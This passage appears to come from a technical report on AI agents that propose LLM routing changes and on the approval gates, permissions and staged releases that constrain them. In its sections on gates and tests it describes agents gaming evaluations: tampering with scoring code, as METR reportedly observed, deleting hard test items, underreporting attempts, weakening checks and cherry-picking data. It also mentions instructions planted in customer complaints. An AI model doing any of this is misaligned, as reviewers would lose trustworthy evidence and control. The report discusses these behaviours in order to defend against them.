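Other limits can make the classes depend on each other even when each has its own floor. *Quality-Constrained Routing over a Fixed Pool of Quantized Mixture-of-Experts Instances* (2026) gives each class its own quality tolerance, but the classes compete for a fixed set of machines, so the method also counts the use of each machine's capacity against a routing choice. A provider's cap on requests per minute would make the shop's classes compete in the same way.

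The shortcut also fails when one model's output becomes another's input. Hua, Karne and colleagues (2026), in *AgentOpt v0.1 Technical Report*, tried all 81 ways to assign nine models to two roles, a planner and a solver that carries out the plan, on questions that need several searches. With the small Ministral 3 8B as planner and Claude Opus 4.6 as solver, 74% of the answers were right. With Opus in both roles, only 32% were right, because Opus as planner tended to answer from memory without calling the solver, which had the search tools. An agent tuning such a system has to test combinations, because it could not have predicted this result from each model's separate scores.

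### Calibrating a threshold

The simplest proposal changes a single threshold. The agent takes requests for which it knows each model's answer, calculates the cost and accuracy that different thresholds would have produced, and picks the cheapest threshold that keeps accuracy above the floor.

An open vLLM project ticket from July 2026 describes a plan to calibrate several kinds of threshold, including the confidence needed to put a request in a class and the score at which a request moves to a stronger model. The calibration would produce an explicit edit to the configuration without changing the live thresholds. Each edit would come with a report on quality, false positives, false negatives, cost and anything that got worse.

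*Auto Routing Benchmark* tests a router from LiteLLM, which makes software that passes requests to many providers' models. The router compares each prompt with labelled examples and sends it to the strongest model if the match scores below a threshold. LiteLLM had three Gemini models answer the same 300 prompts once each. Every threshold selects from these 900 answers, so trying another one needs no new calls. LiteLLM used a separate set of 100 prompts to choose the settings.

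| Threshold | Sent to strongest model | Saving | Win rate against strongest model (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 52% | 47.5% | 48.2% (45.8–50.5%) |
| 0.2 | 38% | 58.2% | 46.8% (44.0–49.5%) |

A win rate of 50% would mean a judge model found the router's answers as good overall as the strongest model's. Suppose the limits are a saving of at least 50% and a win rate of at least 45%, with 95% confidence. The threshold of 0.3 saves too little, and the win-rate interval for 0.2 extends down to 44%, which is below the limit. The agent should propose neither threshold, and should perhaps ask for more graded prompts.

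LiteLLM also included a control that any calibration could copy. It kept the mix of models that a rule-based router had chosen but assigned them to prompts at random. The example-based router at 0.2 beat this control by 7.7 points at about the same cost. The rule-based router beat it by only 2.3 points (interval −0.2 to 4.8), so its choices may have been no better than random assignment.

### What does a language model add?

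A lookup table can solve the problem with separate floors, and an ordinary optimiser can handle thresholds. The optimiser is a program that uses the scores of earlier settings to pick the next ones to try. A tuning agent that uses a language model is only worth the trouble if it finds edits that these methods can't.

Suppose the shop's model A answers 85% of questions about missing parcels correctly, compared with 75% for model B, and the two do equally well on the other nine tenths of the class. An agent that reads the failed conversations might notice that the whole gap comes from missing parcels and suggest a new class for them, which stays with model A while the rest moves to model B. The shop would then save $8,640 a month with no extra wrong answers, if its classifier can tell missing-parcel questions from the others. An optimiser that can change only the entries already in version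 12 would never find this edit. A language model can also rewrite the prompts that a router or its classifier uses, which have no parameter for an optimiser to adjust.

In published comparisons, ordinary optimisers mostly do better than methods that rely on a language model when the choices are already defined. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) compared nine methods, giving each 24 hours to tune the training of a small language model. With 14 settings to adjust, the best ordinary optimiser reached 0.9768 bits per byte (lower is better), compared with 0.9862 for the best language-model method and 0.9873 for random search. Two of the language-model methods kept proposing settings that made training run out of memory about as often as random search did, even though they could see the earlier failures.

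Being able to edit the code helped. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.9770 that way, about the same as the best optimiser. The best result, 0.9739, came from a hybrid in which an ordinary optimiser made 70% of the proposals alone and shared its internal state with Opus for the rest. Each method ran only three times, so the smaller differences are weak evidence. *Greedy Is a Strong Default* (2026) also found an ordinary optimiser slightly ahead on average for continuous settings.

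Hua and colleagues ran the comparison closest to routing. They asked a language model to recommend combinations of models, largely from descriptions. Its recommendations were good for graduate-level science questions, where the strongest model was also the best choice, but bad for the search task and a test of calling software functions. A statistical method that repeatedly tested whichever combination had the highest optimistic estimate of performance found one within a point of the best on the search task. Across four tasks, this method cut the cost of evaluation by 62–76% compared with testing every combination.

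That is a warning against agents that propose from reputation. It is weaker evidence about agents that read measurements first, though habit can still be strong. In *Agentic Optimization* (2026), where language models choose algorithms for engineering design, Claude launched the same well-known algorithm in every run. The paper attributes part of the agents' advantage to tuning that a practitioner would skip, so a fair test would need tuned baselines.

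The better evidence for language models comes from work on rewriting prompts. *GEPA* (2025) reports that its optimiser outperformed several others, including MIPROv2. *Explore More, Validate Less* (2026) describes GEPA as examining records of failed runs, diagnosing the errors and revising the instructions, and MIPROv2 as running a statistical search over combinations of instructions and examples. In the shop's case, an agent working like GEPA would read the failed conversations, while one working like MIPROv2 would, roughly speaking, read only the scores.

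None of these studies tuned a routing file, and the newest models in the studies by Hua, Ferreira and their colleagues date from early 2026. For now, it would be sensible to let the optimiser choose models and thresholds and have the language model suggest classes and prompts. Both kinds of suggestion need to go through the same replay.

### Why the best candidate looks better than it is

Trying many candidates creates a problem that trying one does not. Suppose the agent tries twenty edits, all with a true accuracy of 93%, and grades each on 1,000 independent requests. Chance moves each score by about 0.8 points, which is the standard error. The highest of twenty such scores will on average be 1.87 standard errors too high:

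$$1.87 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.93 \times 0.07}{1000}} = 1.87 \times 0.0081 \approx 0.015$$

The winner therefore appears to be 94.5% accurate when it is really 93% accurate, an overstatement of 1.5 points. About nine times in ten, at least one of the twenty candidates will score 94% or more and look as good as model A. The overstatement grows slowly with the number of candidates, reaching two points with a hundred. Testing on four times as many requests would halve it. If all the candidates answer the same requests, they share some of the luck, and the shared part doesn't affect which one wins. If half of the variation is shared, the overstatement with twenty candidates falls to about 1.1 points.

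Real candidates differ in quality, so some of the winner's lead is genuine. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for the rest:

$$\text{overstatement} = \frac{e^2}{s^2 + e^2} \times \sqrt{s^2 + e^2} \times \kappa$$

Here *e* is the chance error in a candidate's score, *s* is the true spread among candidates, and κ is 1.87 for twenty candidates. If the true spread is also 0.8 points, the winner will score about 2.1 points above the average candidate, and half of that lead will be real. The formula assumes fresh test items and bell-shaped variation.

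Loops that reuse their test items can do much worse. Hu and Tang had Qwen models rewrite their own instructions, four versions at a time, and keep the best version if it beat the current one. After many rounds on the same 16 items, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on 600 separate items. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points. After the first round, only 4–39% of the rewrites were real improvements. Stricter rules for accepting a rewrite did not reliably beat simply keeping the best, possibly because a current version with a lucky score is already hard to replace. The shop's current file may also have been chosen for a lucky score, so the agent should measure it again on the same requests as the candidate.

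### When the cheapest router that passes then fails

An agent that looks for the lowest cost can propose a model that passed the accuracy floor by chance. Suppose ten very cheap candidates are each 91% accurate, one point below the shop's floor for order status. In a test on 1,000 requests, each has about a one-in-seven chance of scoring 92% or more. If their results are independent, there is a nearly 80% chance that at least one will pass, and the agent will then propose it because it is cheap.

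Hu, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *When the Cheapest Feasible Router Fails*, measured how often this happens. They used RouterBench, a collection of stored model answers and their costs, grouped into 19 families of tasks. In each family, 20% of the data served to build a menu of routers, 20% to audit them and 60% as a final test. The routers could decline to answer, so each contract set both a ceiling on errors (30%, 50% or 70% of the answers given) and a floor on the share of requests answered (40% or 60%). The researchers repeated the exercise with 20 random splits and compared several rules for choosing a router:

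| Rule for deployment | How often a router was deployed | Share of those that broke the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest router that passes the audit | 91.8% | 32.2% |
| Router chosen on other data, if it then passes the audit | 63.0% | 21.1% |
| Router that passes with 5 points to spare | 87.7% | 7.3% |
| Router that passes with 10 points to spare | 86.3% | 1.8% |
| MARC-P | 85.8% | 0.7% |

MARC-P is the researchers' own rule. It allows for the uncertainty in each router's score, then requires a further margin of 5 points. Like the two fixed-margin rules, it may choose a safer router that costs up to 25% more than the cheapest qualifying one. It usually replaced the cheapest router with another, and it rejected every router in 14% of cases.

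MARC-P's safer routers cost on average about 2.4 times as much per request as the cheapest ones that passed, and the gap was wider when both rules deployed a router. A fixed margin of 10 points performed almost as well at a similar price. A shop with one engineer might well prefer that simpler rule, though with a margin suited to its own scale, since 10 points would rule out nearly every change to a class at 94%.

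The second row of the table surprised me less than it may surprise a manager

 who has asked for a fresh check and got one. A router whose true error rate sits exactly on the limit passes a fresh check about half the time, and may then fail the next one. New data removes the advantage of a lucky score, but only a margin protects against a candidate that is too close to the limit.

The 32% failure rate doesn't apply to the shop. More than half of the failures were routers that answered too few requests while keeping their error rate within the limit, but the shop's file always sends a request somewhere. The answers also came from stored benchmarks, so only the sample changed between audit and test. However, routers that learn from the text of each request broke the contract at a similar rate, in 334 of 983 deployments (34%).

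### A final test on unseen requests

The remedy is to choose a candidate using one set of requests and report its results on another. The agent can compare its twenty candidates on the first 1,000 requests as many times as needed. It then makes no further changes to the winner and runs both it and the incumbent on requests that weren't used to choose it. The shop should divide the two sets by customer, because otherwise questions about the same parcel may appear in both.

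The final test must be large enough to estimate the gain reliably. Hu and Tang found that 64 unseen items removed the average bias from a loop's reported gain, but single estimates were still off by about 6 points. The test requests can also be used only once. If the winner fails and the agent tries the runner-up on the same requests, it is using them to choose a candidate, so the runner-up needs new ones. The shop will keep getting new order-status questions, but it has to grade them.

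### Did tuning improve LiteLLM's router?

A test by LiteLLM shows why a reviewer should ask which requests a result comes from. In *AutoRouter*, Lo describes a router that scores each prompt on seven signals, such as code, technical terms and length. On 240 prompts, the router reached 90.8% accuracy with its default settings and 95.2% with settings tuned to the workload, compared with 94.9% when every prompt went to Claude Opus.

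Lo writes that the test set stayed fixed, and advises readers to start with a held-out sample of their own traffic. But he doesn't say which prompts were used for tuning. If they were the same 240 prompts as the test set, some of the gain is selection error. On a set that size, the best of twenty equally good settings would appear to gain as much as 3.5 points by luck, and somewhat less if all twenty were tested on the same prompts.

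The margin of error is wide, at about 2.7 points either side of the 95.2%. For the 4.4-point gain, it is between 2.6 and 4.7 points, depending on how many prompts the tuning fixed and how many it broke. The gain may therefore be real for those prompts, but the lead over Opus is 0.3 points, less than one prompt out of 240.

It is also unclear what the accuracy figures measure. They more likely measure correct answers than correct choices of model tier, because a router that always picked Opus could hardly choose the right tier for 94.9% of a balanced mix of prompts. However, Lo calls the remaining 4.8% a classification error rate, which suggests that accuracy means choosing the right tier. Neither 95.2% nor 94.9% corresponds to a whole number of prompts out of 240, so the figures may be averages over several runs or categories. The test does not appear in LiteLLM's *Public Benchmarks*, a list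 of results with links to their methods.

The company's *Auto Routing Benchmark*, which kept its 100 tuning prompts separate from its 300 test prompts, found less encouraging results for routers of this kind. Fitting the rule-based router raised its win rate from 39.8% to 41.5%, well within the margin of error, and nearly doubled its cost. On the 90 questions with a checkable answer, the number of correct answers fell from 76 to 71. The benchmark is better designed than Lo's test, but it used different models and prompts, so it doesn't refute Lo's result.

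### What a proposal contains

The vLLM project has drafted a format for proposals in another open ticket from July 2026. Each proposal would include the source data, the edit, the reasons for it, the parts of the configuration it affects, the expected changes and risks, and details of validation and rollback. The project's existing tools for comparing and activating configurations should be able to read these proposals. The format is still a design, and vLLM Semantic Router (2026) calls its roadmap for the second half of the year "not a promise that every item ships".

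A proposal for the shop's order-status questions could fill in those fields as follows. All the figures are hypothetical.

```yaml
proposal: order-status-to-model-B

sources:
  incumbent: routing file, version 12
  choosing: 1,000 replayed questions, 20 candidates
  final_test: 3,100 replayed questions, different customers

patch: |
  - version: 12
  + version: 13
    routes:
  -   order_status: { model: A, fallback: C }
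  +   order_status: { model: B, fallback: A }

affects: order_status only (600,000 requests a month)

rationale: >
  This class is half of the monthly bill. Model B is the
  cheapest model that meets the 92% floor.

evidence:
  model_A_right: 2,914 of 3,100 (94.0%)
  model_B_right: 2,883 of 3,100 (93.0%)
  only_A_right: 93
  only_B_right: 62
  loss: 1.0 point (95% confidence that it is below 1.7)
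  score_when_chosen: 94.5% (best of 20, so too high)

expected_effect:
  cost: -$9,600 a month
  wrong_answers: +6,000 a month
  saving_per_extra_wrong_answer: $1.60 ($0.94 if loss is 1.7)

risks:
  - On missing parcels, B got 233 of 310 right and A got 264.
    The whole net loss is here.
  - If missing parcels rise from 10% to 30% of the class,
    B's accuracy falls to about 89%.
  - If B times out on 10% of questions, the saving is $8,400.
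  - At $1.25 an error, the switch loses money if the true
    loss exceeds 1.28 points. The test does not rule this out.

alternative: >
  Put missing parcels in a new class and keep them on model A.
  Estimated saving $8,640, no extra wrong answers. Not tested:
  the classifier needs labelled examples first.

validation:
  file_is_valid: yes
  routing_probes: 40 of 40 went to the expected class

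rollback: version 12
```

The routing probes are short test requests with a known destination. vLLM Semantic Router's *recipes* ticket (2026) calls for three kinds of probe with each of the project's ready-made configurations: requests that should match a rule, requests that shouldn't, and some near the boundary. At the shop, "my parcel never came and I want my money back" would be a boundary case, since it mentions an order but belongs under refunds.

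Two entries, the number of candidates and the alternative, go beyond the vLLM draft. The reviewer can use the first to judge how much to discount the winning score, and the second to see what else the agent found. Here the alternative may be the more useful entry. Compared with splitting the class, moving all the questions saves an extra $960 a month but adds 6,000 wrong answers, a saving of 16 cents per wrong answer. A reviewer could reasonably send the proposal back and ask for the labelled examples.

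The draft also excludes rules that a language model writes without evaluation evidence, and proposals that activate themselves while the router is handling requests. A rejected proposal must not affect the running system. A separate vLLM project ticket covers approval and activation.

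## How does an approval gate limit what the agent can do?

An approval gate restrains the tuning agent only if the agent has no other way to change the live routing file. If the shop's agent runs under an engineer's account that can write to the router, nothing enforces the gate, and a bug or a misread instruction is enough to bypass it. The shop has to settle the agent's permissions before it writes any approval rules.

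### Who can do what

The shop might divide the work like this:

| Action | Who can do it | What if the tuning agent can? |
|---|---|---|
| Read costs and graded answers | Agent, test service, reviewer | It needs to, except for the final test |
| Write a proposal | Agent, engineers | It needs to |
| Edit tests, grades or accuracy floors | Staff who own the tests | It could make a weak candidate pass |
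| Approve a proposal | Reviewer | It could approve its own |
| Put an approved version into force | Release service | It could skip the gate |
| Roll back | Release service, engineer on duty | It could undo a later safety fix |

People can combine roles, so in a small shop one engineer may own the tests and approve the proposals. But the agent needs its own account, because the software enforces these rules by account.

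GitHub, which hosts code and configuration files, can enforce much of this. A team can protect the branch that holds the live file and require every change to arrive as a pull request, a proposed edit that others can inspect before it merges. The team can also require approvals and passing automatic checks. The agent's account can create branches and open pull requests, but it can't approve its own pull requests. By default, administrators can bypass these rules, and so can an agent with an administrator's credentials.

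Protecting the routing file isn't enough, because many routers also have a management interface through which other programs can change their settings directly. The vLLM Semantic Router roadmap for the second half of 2026 lists authenticating and isolating that interface as open work. Until the project finishes it, a company that uses the router would be wise to let only its release service reach the interface over the network. Another open ticket is to authenticate the programs that report outcomes to the router. Anyone who can submit false outcomes can change the evidence for a proposal without touching the routing file.

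### Which fields can the agent edit?

GitHub can require approval from the named owners of particular files, but these rules cover whole files. To restrict the agent to certain fields, the shop needs a check of its own that compares the old and new files value by value. It might use a list like this one:

```yaml
agent_may_edit:
  version: next_number_only
  routes.order_status.model:    [A, B, C]
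  routes.order_status.fallback: [A, C]
  classes.order_status.min_confidence:
    { min: 0.75, max: 0.90, largest_step: 0.05 }
everything_else: reject
```

This list permits the proposal to move order-status questions to model B with model A as the fallback. It rejects any edit to `fallback_after`, because changing that waiting time can raise costs. If the agent cut it from eight seconds to half a second under version 12, most order-status questions would time out and go to model C. If all of them did, the class would cost $36,000 a month instead of $12,000, plus whatever the provider charged for the abandoned calls.

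GitHub normally takes the instructions for an automatic check from the pull request that triggers it, so an agent could loosen the check in the same edit that the check is supposed to examine. The shop can prevent this by keeping the check in a separate repository that the agent can't write to.

Misspelt field names are a more ordinary risk. Version 0.3 of the vLLM router warns about field names it doesn't recognise. The gate should reject any agent edit that triggers this warning. Otherwise, a typo such as `falback: A` could leave a class without a fallback unless the reviewer spotted the missing letter.

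Tight limits also block good ideas. The most promising suggestion in the shop's proposal was to put missing parcels in their own class, but the list above doesn't let the agent create classes. An engineer would have to write that edit, which seems reasonable because a new class changes which questions every later test covers.

### Tests that the agent can't touch

An agent that can edit its tests can make a routing file look better without improving it. In the final test of the shop's proposal, model A got 2,914 of 3,100 questions right and model B got 2,883. The test included 310 questions about missing parcels, of which model A got 264 right and model B got 233. If the agent deleted those 310 questions as "ambiguous", both models would score 2,650 out of 2,790, or 95.0%, and the one-point loss would disappear.

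Models can cheat without being told to. METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do, reported in June 2025 that recent frontier models had cheated on its tasks, in some cases by tampering with the scoring code.

*I Stopped Prompting My Agent*, a blog post from the router company Manifest, describes a small loop in which an agent revises the rules for sorting the author's email. The agent can edit the rules but not the file that scores them, and an append-only log records every attempt. In an earlier version, one model sorted the emails and rated its own confidence. It always reported high confidence, but the results were mediocre.

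An agent can hack a score even if it can't edit the file that produces it, though the post's author claims otherwise. He partly concedes this later, when he notes that his rules could match all his past corrections and still fail on new email. His remedy is to hide recent data from the agent. The shop should likewise deny its agent read access to the final test. The author describes only his own set-up and includes no measurements, but his division of files would suit a much larger system.

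The log of attempts also belongs with the protected data. The winning score is listed in the order-status proposal as the best of twenty, so the reviewer discounts it by about 1.5 points. If the agent kept the log and reported only five attempts, the reviewer would discount the score by only 0.9 points. A test service that runs every candidate can count the attempts instead.

Version 0.3 of the vLLM router lets authors write tests inside the routing policy. An agent with permission to edit the policy could therefore edit those tests in the same change. The tests that decide approval should be kept outside the policy, somewhere the agent can't edit.

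### One proposal on its way through the gate

The vLLM project opened a ticket in July 2026 for approving changes that an agent proposes. Each change would go through validation, a diff, evaluation, approval, activation and, if necessary, rollback. The ticket leaves most details open, so the following account uses the shop's proposal to fill them in.

Validation checks whether the router can use the file. The software confirms that models A and B exist, that every class has a route and that the edit stays within the permitted fields. Validation runs first because it takes almost no compute.

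The diff shows the reviewer what would change. A related vLLM project ticket rules out a separate configuration format for proposals, so the reviewer would read the same fields that the router later loads. A one-line change can still have a large effect that the diff doesn't show. The dashboard in version 0.3 can help by tracing a test prompt through the rules without sending it to a model. A reviewer could enter "my parcel never came" and see whether it would now go to model B.

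Evaluation tests the routing decisions before the answers, because there is no point in paying for 3,100 graded answers if the edit sends complaints to the wrong class. The planned flow also has to include a step for when an evaluation shows a regression. At the shop, the proposal would return to the agent with the results, and nothing would change for customers.

Approval may or may not involve a person. The ticket requires every proposal to pass the "configured gates" before it takes effect, and mentions both reviewers and automatic checks. It rules out automatic activation "without explicit policy", which implies that a company could write a policy allowing it. A company that wants a person to decide every change would have to configure the gate that way.

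Activating a new configuration creates a versioned snapshot, which contains a complete copy of the configuration and the information needed to undo the change. A complete copy is safer than a patch because a patch's result depends on what the file contained before. Rolling back to version 12, for example, means loading its snapshot rather than working out how to reverse the edit.

A snapshot of the routing file doesn't record everything that affects the answers. The name "model B" may refer to a different model next month if the provider updates it. vLLM's plans for systems made of several models include a proposed "resolution lock", which would record the exact model revisions, software and hardware in use. The lock can't freeze a model that runs on another company's machines, but it can record what the provider reported at the time. The shop could then at least see that the model it approved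 has been replaced.

### When does an approval go out of date?

An approval applies to a particular edit, tested against a particular version of the file. If the agent adds another change to the pull request after the reviewer accepts the switch to model B, GitHub can cancel the existing approval automatically, but only if the team has turned that setting on.

The problem is harder to notice when the proposal stays the same and the live file changes. Suppose the shop has two proposals waiting, both tested against version 12. One moves order-status questions to model B, which is 93% accurate on them. The other lowers the confidence threshold, which adds 60,000 questions to the order-status class, many of them complaints. Model A gets 85% of the added questions right, and model B gets 75%.

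| Change | Accuracy of the order-status class | Meets the 92% floor? |
|---|---|---|
| Switch to model B only | 93.0% | Yes |
| Lower threshold only, with model A | 93.2% | Yes |
| Both | 91.4% | No |

A reviewer could approve each edit on good evidence and still put into effect a file that breaks the shop's rule. The edits affect different lines, so the version-control software would merge them without reporting a conflict. GitHub can require a branch to include the latest changes before it merges, which forces the automatic checks to run again on the combined file. To catch the violation, the shop would have to make the accuracy test one of those checks.

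The release service can enforce a match between the files the reviewer saw and those present at activation. When the reviewer approves, the system stores hashes of the candidate file, the version it replaces and the test results. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and any edit to the file changes it. Just before activation, the release service recalculates the hashes and stops if any of them differ from the stored ones.

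An approval can also become outdated, since a price cut can remove the saving and a courier strike can change the questions. The vLLM project's ticket lists expired approvals among the cases to handle but doesn't set a time limit. On GitHub, a job waiting for a reviewer before deployment fails after 30 days. The shop might let approvals expire after two weeks, or sooner if either model's price or version changes.

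### Limits that no saving can override

Some rules shouldn't be traded off against cost. The vLLM Semantic Router roadmap treats authorisation, safety, data residency, explicit denials and context compatibility as hard constraints. Data residency rules restrict the countries in which a company may process its customers' data. Context compatibility means roughly that a model must be able to take in the whole conversation.

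An optimiser would handle these rules badly if the shop expressed them as costs. Suppose the shop counted a breach of its residency rule as $5,000 a month, and model B ran in a country that the rule excludes. The switch saves $9,600, so the optimiser would recommend the breach. The shop can avoid this by removing forbidden models before it compares prices, which adds one condition to the earlier cost problem:

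$$m_g \in P_g \quad\text{for every class } g$$

Here *m* is the model that the file chooses for a class, and *P* is the set of models permitted for that class. A model outside *P* can't be chosen, however much it would save. A vLLM project ticket on coordinating several self-adjusting parts of a service likewise puts task quality, safety and service targets first, and considers cost and energy only among the options that meet them. If the evidence is missing or covers too few cases, the system should make no recommendation.

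The limit on which models are permitted has to apply to fallbacks as well as first choices. If a routing file sends medical questions to an approved model but names an unapproved one as its fallback, it will appear to work correctly until the first outage, when those questions go to the unapproved model.

A second check, at the moment of each request, protects the company if a bad file gets through. Help Net Security's *Traefik Labs adds policy-aware failover and audit trails to AI inference grids* (2026) describes a commercial design in which one program reads each prompt and recommends a model, and a separate gateway checks the recommendation against what the caller is allowed to use. If a site fails, the gateway moves its traffic to other permitted sites and refuses restricted requests when no permitted site is available. The article reports a vendor's announcement and gives no test results.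 Still, the separation is sound, because a mistake in the recommending program can't by itself send restricted data to the wrong place.

These checks depend on knowing who is asking. According to another ticket on the vLLM roadmap, callers can forge the headers that identify them if the company hasn't set up external authorisation. The router also doesn't run tools, according to the roadmap. The router can hide the refund tool from a model, but only the software that issues refunds can guarantee that nobody gets one without permission.

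### Release in stages

Approving the order-status proposal would normally start a trial, because the evidence so far comes from old questions. The plan in the coordination ticket is a replay, then a shadow run, then canaries in several stages.

At the shop, the shadow run could last a few days and would show whether model B can handle live parcel data and load. The 5% canary would then cover about 1,000 order-status questions a day. The shop should select customers for the canary rather than individual questions, so that the same model answers a customer's question and any follow-up.

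A canary is useful only with a stopping rule, a result fixed in advance that ends the trial. Timeouts and calls to the support desk show up within hours, so a sharp rise in either can stop the canary at once. Wrong delivery dates take longer to find because the shop has to wait for the courier's record. Suppose the shop checks the first 2,000 canary answers against that record and stops the trial if 170 or more are wrong, compared with the about 140 expected at 93% accuracy.

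| True accuracy of model B | Chance that the rule stops the canary |
|---|---|
| 93% | under 1% |
| 92% | 22% |
| 91% | 79% |
| 90% | 99% |

The rule reliably catches a model that is three points worse than expected but usually misses one that is one point worse. A stricter threshold would catch more bad models but also stop more good ones. If each error costs $1.25, wrongly stopping a good model costs the shop about $70 for each day the switch is delayed. Using a 90% accurate model for all order-status traffic would lose about $680 a day, so the shop should lean towards stopping.

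These chances apply to one check of 2,000 answers. Teams often check the figures every day instead, and each check is another opportunity for a false alarm. With an ordinary 5% test, ten evenly spaced checks of accumulating data raise the probability of a false alarm to about 19%. A team that checks daily should use a stricter threshold for each check.

The shop also needs to know that the change happened. The coordination ticket keeps separate records of the recommendation, the approval, the acknowledgement that the system made the change, and the measured outcome. If one of the shop's four router servers fails to load version 13, a quarter of the questions still go to model A, and the measured saving is $7,200 a month instead of $9,600. Without the acknowledgement record, the agent might conclude that model B costs more than its bills suggested.

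Rollback should be quicker than release. The release service can restore the previous version as soon as the stopping rule applies, because a person has already approved that version. It should not choose freely among older versions, since one of them may lack a recent safety rule or name a model that the provider has withdrawn. Rollback changes only future answers, so the shop may need to send corrections to customers who already received wrong delivery dates.

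### Why the agent should have to wait

A loop that responds to every new measurement can keep reversing its own changes. Suppose the shop moves all order-status questions to model B, which slows down under the load and times out. A week later, model A looks better in the records, so the agent proposes moving everything back. With no load, model B then does well in the next replay, and the agent recommends it again. The evidence supports each proposal, so a reviewer who sees them one at a time might approve them all.

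Chance can cause the same pattern. If two models offer equally good value and the agent always picks the past week's leader, it will switch about every second week, or about 26 times a year, with no benefit.

The coordination ticket proposes change budgets and waiting periods to prevent such oscillation. A change budget caps how much can change in a given time. For example, the shop might allow a fifth of the order-status traffic to move each week. If model B slows down above 70% of the questions, the shop would see the problem at 80% and could go back to 60% instead of zero. A waiting period blocks further proposals for a class until the shop has graded the results of the last one.

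Both limits also delay good changes. Moving a fifth of the traffic each week gives up about $4,500, or two weeks of the full saving. The shop might accept that loss for its largest class and use bigger steps for a small one. Rollbacks and urgent safety fixes should be exempt from both limits.

Waiting also makes the results easier to interpret. If the shop changes the model and the confidence threshold in the same week and accuracy drops, it can't tell which change caused the drop. The ticket calls for testing each setting alone before anyone claims a benefit from adjusting several together. It also keeps the routing rules and the controls for the machines that run the models separate, each with its own approvals and rollbacks. A coordinator must put dependent changes in order. Otherwise, one team could shut down model B's idle machines on the day another team sends it half a million questions.

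### Conversations already in progress

A new routing file can do harm when it takes effect if it moves a conversation to another model halfway through. Suppose model A has queried the parcel database for a tracking history, and version 13 of the file moves the conversation to model B before the reply arrives. Model B then receives the result of a query it didn't send.

vLLM's *Session-Aware Agentic Routing* tested rules for preventing such switches. The router keeps the same model while it waits for a tool's reply, and whenever a conversation relies on data that only one provider holds. It can choose again after a pause or when the task changes. The project simulated 21,600 turns of conversation, made up of six workloads with 200 sessions each and 18 turns per session:

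| Routing policy | Model switches | Unsafe switches | Change in quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose afresh at every turn | 9,709 | 3,836 | 0 |
| Keep the first model | 340 | 0 | −0.143 |
| Session-aware | 2,011 | 0 | −0.045 |

The session-aware policy made 79.29% fewer switches than a router that chose afresh each time. It made no unsafe switches, but this is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because the test counted a switch as unsafe in the situations where the policy forbids one. Keeping the first model throughout was just as safe but lost about three times as much quality as the policy did, which is a more informative result. A trial on real servers handled 2,896 requests without breaking the rules. The project ran all these tests itself.

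Switching models can also waste money. A provider may charge less for the part of a long conversation that its model has already processed, but a new model has to process the whole conversation at full price. In the simulation, the session-aware policy cut model costs by an estimated 78.71%, but that figure depends on assumed prices and sessions.

The tests covered a router that chooses a model at each turn, but not the release of a new routing file. The danger is the same, so the shop should apply version 13 to new conversations and let existing ones finish under version 12. A canary should also apply only to new conversations. So should a rollback, so some customers will stay with model B for a while after the shop withdraws it. If model B's answers are dangerous and not just less accurate, the shop should end those conversations or pass them to staff.

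### What exists so far

The vLLM project has released many of the parts, but the approval process that would connect them was still a plan in the summer of 2026. vLLM Semantic Router's *Router Learning adaptation, protection, experience, and recipe-learning roadmap* (2026) says its offline proposal and approval work should not be taken as production-complete. The router already has a separate mechanism for adjusting its choice of model online within fixed limits.

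| Part | State |
|---|---|
| Policy versions that operators can shadow, activate and revert | In version 0.3, June 2026 |
| Replay records and session-aware routing | In version 0.3 |
| Tuning by an agent, with human and automatic approval (ticket 2340) | Open in August 2026 |
| Approval, activation and rollback of an agent's proposals (ticket 2367) | Open in August 2026 |
| Change budgets, waiting periods and staged canaries (ticket 2559) | Open in August 2026 |

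The project's October 2026 announcements were about models, none of which is an approval system. *What is Decision 3.0?* (gen-ai.news, 2026) reports the release of five open models that answer multiple-choice, yes/no and scoring questions about text and images. *vLLM Semantic Router Releases d3-ultra* (gen-ai.news, 2026) reports the release later that month of a model with 27 billion parameters that also accepts video.

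Such models do give a gate more to check, however. If the shop replaced its classifier with one of them, the routing file could stay the same, but a confidence score of 0.80 might no longer mean what it did. According to the vLLM roadmap, for example, the thresholds in the project's image-routing file needed recalibration after developers corrected faults in the software that interprets images. A gate that checks only edits to the routing file would let a change of classifier through without a test.

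In the next version, 0.4, the vLLM project aims for a self-improving router whose loop also covers its program code and the training of its classifiers, with every change open to review and reversal. A reviewer of routing rules can compare two accuracy figures and a price, but reviewing code and retrained classifiers takes different skills and probably different people.

### What still gets through

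An approval gate can't detect when accurate figures are misleading. Suppose the agent chooses which week of questions to replay and picks one in which only 3% of order-status questions were about missing parcels, instead of the usual 10%. The measured loss with model B then falls from 1 point to 0.3 points, though every number in the proposal is correct. The test service, rather than the agent, should therefore choose the sample. Customers also write much of what the agent reads, and one could plant an instruction in a complaint. With the permissions described above, the worst immediate result is a bad proposal that may still persuade the reviewer.

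Small losses can also add up. Suppose the shop accepts any loss below 1.28 points, and the agent makes five proposals over a year that each lower accuracy by 0.8 points. Each is within the margin, but together they reduce accuracy from 94% to 90%, which adds 24,000 wrong answers a month. The 92% floor would stop the third proposal. For a class without a floor, the shop would also need to compare each candidate with a fixed older version, such as version 12, to prevent this gradual decline.

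An approval shows only that someone with the right account clicked a button. The vLLM project wants its dashboard to display the evaluation results beside each proposal. That would make careful review easier, but a reviewer could still approve the change without reading the results.

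## What have organisations that built such loops reported?

Few organisations have publicly described a loop in which software proposes routing changes and people approve them. The fullest account is from Abnormal, a cybersecurity company, which described in October 2026 how it chooses models for Nora, its in-house coding agent. The other accounts describe loops that either have no approval step or have one but no reported results from live use.

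### Abnormal's one-cent router

Nora gets work from engineers through Slack, GitHub and Jira, and from automated feedback. Before each coding session, a language model reads the request and picks the model, its reasoning effort and the coding tool that will run it. GPT models run in OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's models in Claude Code. The choice holds for the whole session, which avoids switching models mid-task and lets Nora reuse text the provider has already processed.

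The routing policy is a prompt in ordinary prose that describes the strengths and relative cost of each recommended model and sets the goal of getting the best value for money. The routing model also receives some details of the pull request, but it is meant to judge the size of the request itself, so fixing a formatting error counts as a small job even in a 6,000-line pull request. Each decision costs about a cent and comes with a one-line reason. Engineers can overrule the decision by naming a model.

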